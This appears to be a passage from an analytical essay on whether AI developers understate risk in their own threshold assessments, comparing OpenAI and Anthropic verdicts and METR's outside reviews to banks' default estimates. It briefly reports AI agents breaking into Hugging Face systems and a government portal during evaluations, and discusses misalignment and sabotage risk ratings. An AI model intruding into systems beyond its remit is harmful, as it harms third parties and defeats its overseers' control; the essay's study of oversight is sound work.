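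A close rival should have the same effect as scarce capital because it makes caution more expensive. If a competitor is about to release a similar model, the delay in the invented example might cost $20 billion instead of $5 billion, and the owners would accept the delay only if they put the chance of catastrophe above 2%. To test this, researchers could compare a developer's verdicts shortly before rival releases with those at other times. They would have to allow for hurried testing, which can miss a capability even when no one intends to hide it. The pressure might also affect the safeguards rather than the verdict. OpenAI may openly relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection, provided this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk and its safeguards remain stronger than the rival's.

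Finally, developers' verdicts on their own models should be most lenient where no outsider tests the model. Large German banks reported more risk once a more distant supervisor took over. Prescott advised bank supervisors to concentrate on the banks that appear safest, but Anthropic's rules do almost the opposite. They require a full outside review only if the company concludes that a model has crossed the AI research threshold and also withholds important information from the public report. A lenient verdict can therefore spare the company a required review, although the trust that helps oversee Anthropic can request a review at any time.

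Outsiders sometimes disagree with a developer's verdict. For example, METR, an independent evaluator, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. One disagreement could easily be honest. A better test would be to choose at random which models outsiders will examine, and to tell the developer which ones before it reaches its verdict. If the developer were stricter about those models, honest error would be a poor explanation for the difference.

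## AI developers' risk assessments in practice

In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each assessed some of their own models unfavourably, and some of those assessments slowed them down. This counts against the idea that developers routinely understate danger. The evidence for understatement is weaker and mostly concerns borderline cases, where a company had to interpret an uncertain result. Competition seems to have affected the companies' promises more than their risk assessments.

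### OpenAI's high ratings

In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on the web by itself, as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the system had reached that threshold. In February 2026 it took the same precaution in cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Each was the first model OpenAI had treated as High in its area. These decisions suggest that OpenAI doesn't always demand stronger proof when a High classification would be burdensome. However, it announced both decisions when it launched the products, with the safeguards already in place, so outsiders can't tell whether it would have been as cautious if the safeguards had not been ready.

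Astra, the main model in the GPT-6 family, is a better test because OpenAI disclosed a possible risk and paused some of its work on the model before it had finished assessing it. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had preliminary evidence that Astra might reach Critical in cybersecurity. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, it confirmed that Astra had reached Critical, its first finding at that level. The safeguards were expensive, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

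The timing weakens this as evidence of candour. In July, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Few people would then have believed a low cybersecurity risk rating for OpenAI's next model. Similarly, few would believe a bank that reported a low probability of default for a large company whose troubles were in the newspapers.

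In November OpenAI gave its second Critical rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws. The company offers the model only to vetted customers doing authorised security work, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The rating was probably a small burden for OpenAI, because it had already worked out how to handle a Critical model and GPT-6 Cyber's customers want the ability that the rating describes.

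OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and paused some internal training. It said in November that it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Both steps were costly, so OpenAI evidently does act on some unwelcome findings. But the decision concerned its safety standards in general, not whether the model had crossed a capability threshold, so it is weak evidence of how OpenAI judges borderline cases.

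OpenAI was slower to report one incident. In August 2026 it learned that one of its agents had gained access to an Australian government portal in June. It told the Australian government on 10 September, between ten days and six weeks after finding out. The delay may be innocent, since a company needs some time to establish what happened. Such a delay is more like the banks' slowness in recognising losses than like a low estimate of risk.

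### Anthropic's ratings of misalignment and weapons

Anthropic became less confident during the summer of 2026 that its models were free of misalignment, the tendency to pursue goals their developer did not intend. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as very low when it released Claude Opus 5, but as "low rather than very low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September. Anthropic had explained in its August risk report that disclosing incidents its models had caused during cybersecurity evaluations had left it less certain.

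The worse rating didn't stop Anthropic from releasing models. It launched Mythos 5.1 with the new rating and Opus 5.5 three weeks later. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 still rated the risk as low. This fits the expectation that developers will be more open about risk when openness does them little harm. It fits equally well with Anthropic simply being honest, and a company that wanted to hide the risk could have left the rating unchanged.

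Anthropic uses two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and described its judgement on Mythos 5.1 as somewhat uncertain.

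Anthropic also concluded in November that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, after expert teams used the model on demanding scientific tasks. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 days in the test of Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the conclusion but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what result would have changed its mind. Unless Anthropic sets a figure in advance, outsiders can't tell whether it is judging carefully or raising its standard as the models improve.

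Anthropic also revised its thresholds for novel weapons and AI research, according to its August risk report. Verdicts from different months may therefore be based on different standards. The revisions aren't in themselves a sign of leniency, since a revision can make a threshold clearer or stricter.

### Close to the AI research threshold

The AI research threshold is the best place to look for leniency because Anthropic puts a number on it. A model can reach the threshold by being able to replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, which no model yet seems close to doing. For a model to reach it the other way, according to Zinner, Anthropic must "observe or expect" two years' worth of progress, at the earlier rate, in one year. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of this doubling, and likely that the trend will lead to even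 faster progress.

Anthropic measures the pace with an index that combines its models' scores on many tests:

acceleration = recent yearly growth of the index / earlier yearly growth

If the index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, the acceleration is 1.9.

METR examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It had to leave much of what it saw out of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but it published its main estimates. The index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. From all the evidence, METR thought the models were improving at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, also with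 much uncertainty.

Anthropic's own verdict changed within days of METR's report:

| Date in 2026 | Assessment | Acceleration | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's risk report, on models up to 15 July | Less than 2 | Not crossed |
| 22 September | Anthropic on Opus 5.5 | No sustained doubling due to AI | Not crossed |
| 5 November | METR | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Plausibly crossed by 15 July |
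| 9 November | Anthropic on Mythos 5.2 | 1.88 (1.62 to 2.28) | Not crossed, but uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic's share prospectus | No figure | Met, judging by expected future models |

METR's estimate of 1.9 is almost identical to Anthropic's 1.88. METR used Anthropic's index and data, so the two estimates aren't independent, but nothing in them suggests that Anthropic skewed the measurement. An earlier Anthropic estimate, published with its model Haiku 5.5, was lower, at 1.7. Infobae reports that METR attributed the difference to its also counting models Anthropic had not yet released. An assessment based only on released models will be out of date whenever the company is using better ones internally.

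The disagreement was over what to conclude from a figure just below 2. Anthropic re-estimated the acceleration 100 times, and 32 of the results were 2 or higher. It did not treat the threshold as crossed, which is consistent with a rule that a company must act only if a doubling is more likely than not. Mowshowitz thinks a company should have to act unless it can rule out a doubling, which would have meant treating the threshold as crossed. He calls Anthropic's reasons for not triggering the threshold "rather motivated grasping at straws".

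The policy's wording also leaves room for judgement. In a hypothetical case, progress is 2.2 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. This meets the policy's test for the pace, because the pace has more than doubled and AI explains a substantial part of the increase. But AI alone would have raised the pace to only 1.96 times the earlier rate, so anyone who read the policy as requiring AI to double the pace by itself would conclude that the company was still below the threshold. Anthropic's statement about Opus 5.5, that it saw no sustained doubling attributable to AI, could be read either way.

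In a similar close call, Anthropic told the public in August that the acceleration was less than 2, but METR calculated that the figures in the private version of the report implied 1.97. The public statement was true, though METR thought that version understated the acceleration. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers, at both METR and Anthropic, still leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by July.

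Results of 1.97 and 1.88 look like the bunching one would expect if a company were trying to stay below 2, but a pace that really was rising towards 2 would also pass through 1.9. The later figure is the lower one, and nobody thinks progress slowed in between, so the estimates also depend on the method. Mowshowitz also raises the possibility that Anthropic weakened Mythos 5.2 to keep it under the threshold. METR had tested an early version that was stronger at AI research than the released one. Mowshowitz has no direct evidence of the motive, and weakening the released model would not slow research that relies on stronger internal ones.

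### The verdict in the prospectus

Anthropic announced in a document for investors, not in a safety report, that it had met the threshold. In the first version of its prospectus, on 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met it. The price range it set for its shares that day valued the company at up to about $1.02 trillion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

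Several things could have prompted the change. In the United States, investors can sue a company and its directors over misleading statements in a prospectus, which gives both a strong reason to disclose known risks. The New England bankers with greater personal liability also kept more truthful accounts. Investors may also be pleased to hear that a company's research is speeding up. METR's report had appeared five days earlier, and a company that had denied crossing the threshold would have found it awkward to explain the difference. Or progress may simply have sped up. The threshold covers both expected and observed acceleration, so Anthropic could consistently hold that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it but that future models would.

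Anthropic has not published the forecasts behind its decision. Outsiders with access to the data can check whether an acceleration has already happened, but a verdict based on the company's own forecasts is harder for them to check. Anthropic's discretion over those forecasts led to a stricter verdict in this case, but it could lead to a more lenient one at another time that would be equally hard to check.

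### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has usually agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk but has been less satisfied with the evidence. Its first review concerned sabotage, in which a model acts against its developer's interests and contributes to a later catastrophe. Anthropic rated this risk as very low but not negligible for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and gave METR both the full and the redacted drafts (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). METR acknowledged at the time that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. When METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Opus 4.6 in March, it found that Anthropic had on the whole represented the evidence clearly.

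The sharpest criticism came in May, when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. Anthropic had based this argument partly on a survey of its own staff. METR objected that the survey was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and people are poor at judging how much AI helps them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own tests. It would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone.

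In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the assessment that had raised the rating of misalignment risk to low. The reviewers call it relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methods but affirmed that the risk was low.

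This record is more favourable to Anthropic than the German default data are to the banks. METR found no case where Anthropic had reported a high risk as low. But the two slips it found in Anthropic's presentation of its evidence, the miscounted answer and the public account of the acceleration, both made the situation look safer. This is very weak evidence of bias, because if such slips were equally likely to go either way, both would favour the company a quarter of the time. Reviewers checking whether a risk is really low are also more likely to notice mistakes that make it look low, which weakens the evidence further.

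An evaluator's conclusions appear to depend on how much it sees. Anthropic reported in September that METR's testing of Mythos 5.1 and outside testing of Opus 5.5 were both consistent with Anthropic's own assessment of AI research risk. In November, after eleven weeks with the internal data, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by mid-July, before either model came out. The model tests and the November review addressed different questions, since tests of a single model can't show how quickly the whole company is progressing. Still, an outsider who had only tested the models would have had little reason to object to Anthropic's assessment.

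### What outsiders can and cannot check

Anthropic invited METR to do all of this work and controlled what METR could publish. It could have vetoed publication of the October review, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. For the longer assessment, METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR could still disclose the removal and whether its findings depended on the missing material.

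Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing what was driving the acceleration would help other companies go faster and so increase the risk that worried METR. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him as writing that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. His argument is reasonable, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR much as it would otherwise have to trust Anthropic. METR takes no payment for its reviews, though it accepts access and free use of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, according to METR's *Featured Research*. An evaluator that depends on companies to invite it also has some reason not to offend them.

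Anthropic has since promised, also voluntarily, to let outside evaluators work inside the company under different terms from those METR had in October.

Some governments can scrutinize AI developers without an invitation. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, and fine developers that break the rules. Illinois has a law requiring audits of AI developers. The value of an audit depends on what the auditors examine. They can confirm that a company followed every step of its safety framework without finding out whether its risk assessment was right, just as a bank could pass the use test with default estimates that were too low. Congress could also override state laws. According to Mowshowitz, Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, complained that a draft bill the company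 shared with Congress would override significant parts of state law.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic had pledged to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, regardless of what its competitors did, but it dropped that pledge in its February 2026 policy. OpenAI's framework already allowed it to relax its safeguards, within limits, if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Unlike a bank, a developer can report a danger honestly and then relax its own requirements for dealing with it, so it has less need to understate the danger.

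After it crosses the AI research threshold, Anthropic itself plans, among other measures, to record all critical AI development work, search those records for threats from people or AI systems, and test its models' alignment more thoroughly. As for the stricter recommendations for the industry, Anthropic says in its policy that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Mowshowitz's impression from the prospectus was also that Anthropic would slow down only if its competitors did.

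He turned out to be at least partly wrong. On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had postponed the first stage of training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. It would use the time to protect its models better against theft and to raise its alignment standards, and it was moving dozens of staff from model development to security and monitoring. Amodei described this as a precaution, not a response to any incident. According to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, the company's newly listed shares were up 8% at $99. One day's trading can have many causes, but investors did not obviously punish the delay. If caution harms a developer's business less than people assume, the developer has less reason to understate danger.

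Amodei had already answered critics by listing other costly choices, including strict filters on biology questions and a delay to Mythos. Mowshowitz agrees that the costs were substantial.

On the same day as Amodei's announcement, OpenAI proposed that leading developers agree on common capability thresholds and demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one, so that cautious companies would not be at a commercial disadvantage. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that OpenAI cited its pause in September, which it said had hurt its competitive position. The proposal supports the view that caution does more commercial harm to a developer when it has a close rival. It isn't evidence that this has distorted any verdict, and nobody has published a comparison of verdicts made shortly before a rival's release with those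 made at other times.

### A study like those of the banks

The German researchers had hundreds of thousands of loan observations. OpenAI and Anthropic have published perhaps a dozen assessments of models close to a threshold, and they changed some of the thresholds over the same period. In most cases, no outsider fully assessed the same model. With so few assessments, one can find both an honest and a strategic explanation for almost every one.

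A study resembling the comparison of several banks' estimates for one borrower would need several assessments of one model. Researchers could give the developer and a panel of outsiders the same evidence, and ask each of them separately for the probability that the model has crossed a given threshold. For each model they would calculate

gap = outsiders' median probability − developer's probability

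so that a positive gap means the developer was more lenient. They could then estimate

gap = developer effect + δ × C + error

where C is 1 if the developer did not yet have the safeguards that crossing the threshold would require, and 0 if it did. The developer effect removes a company's general optimism or caution, like the bank effect in the German study. Suppose a developer's probabilities are on average 5 percentage points below the outsiders' when its safeguards are ready and 25 points below when they aren't. Then δ is 20 points, and general optimism can't explain it. The strategic view predicts that δ is positive, and the honest view that it is about zero.

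The developer would have to give its probability before it saw the panel's, and the outsiders would need the same access as the developer's own staff. Otherwise a gap might mean only that one side knew more. The researchers would also need many more cases than exist today. If they recorded only which side was more lenient, and the two sides disagreed about ten models, the developer would have to be more lenient on at least nine for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level, because chance alone would produce eight or more slightly more than 5% of the time.

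Like the American loan comparisons, such a study couldn't show who was right. For that, researchers would need an outcome to check the assessments against, as they can check banks' estimates against defaults. They could test each model again a year after its release, using better methods and what users had learned since, and see whether any models that the developer had placed below a threshold were actually above it. This would check assessments of capabilities, but not estimates of the chance of a catastrophe.

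METR's work at Anthropic comes closest to this so far. METR, as an outside evaluator, assessed the same models against the same threshold as Anthropic did, using much of the same data, and the two nearly agreed on the number. But the work involved one company, one evaluator and one threshold, and METR knew Anthropic's answer before it gave its own.
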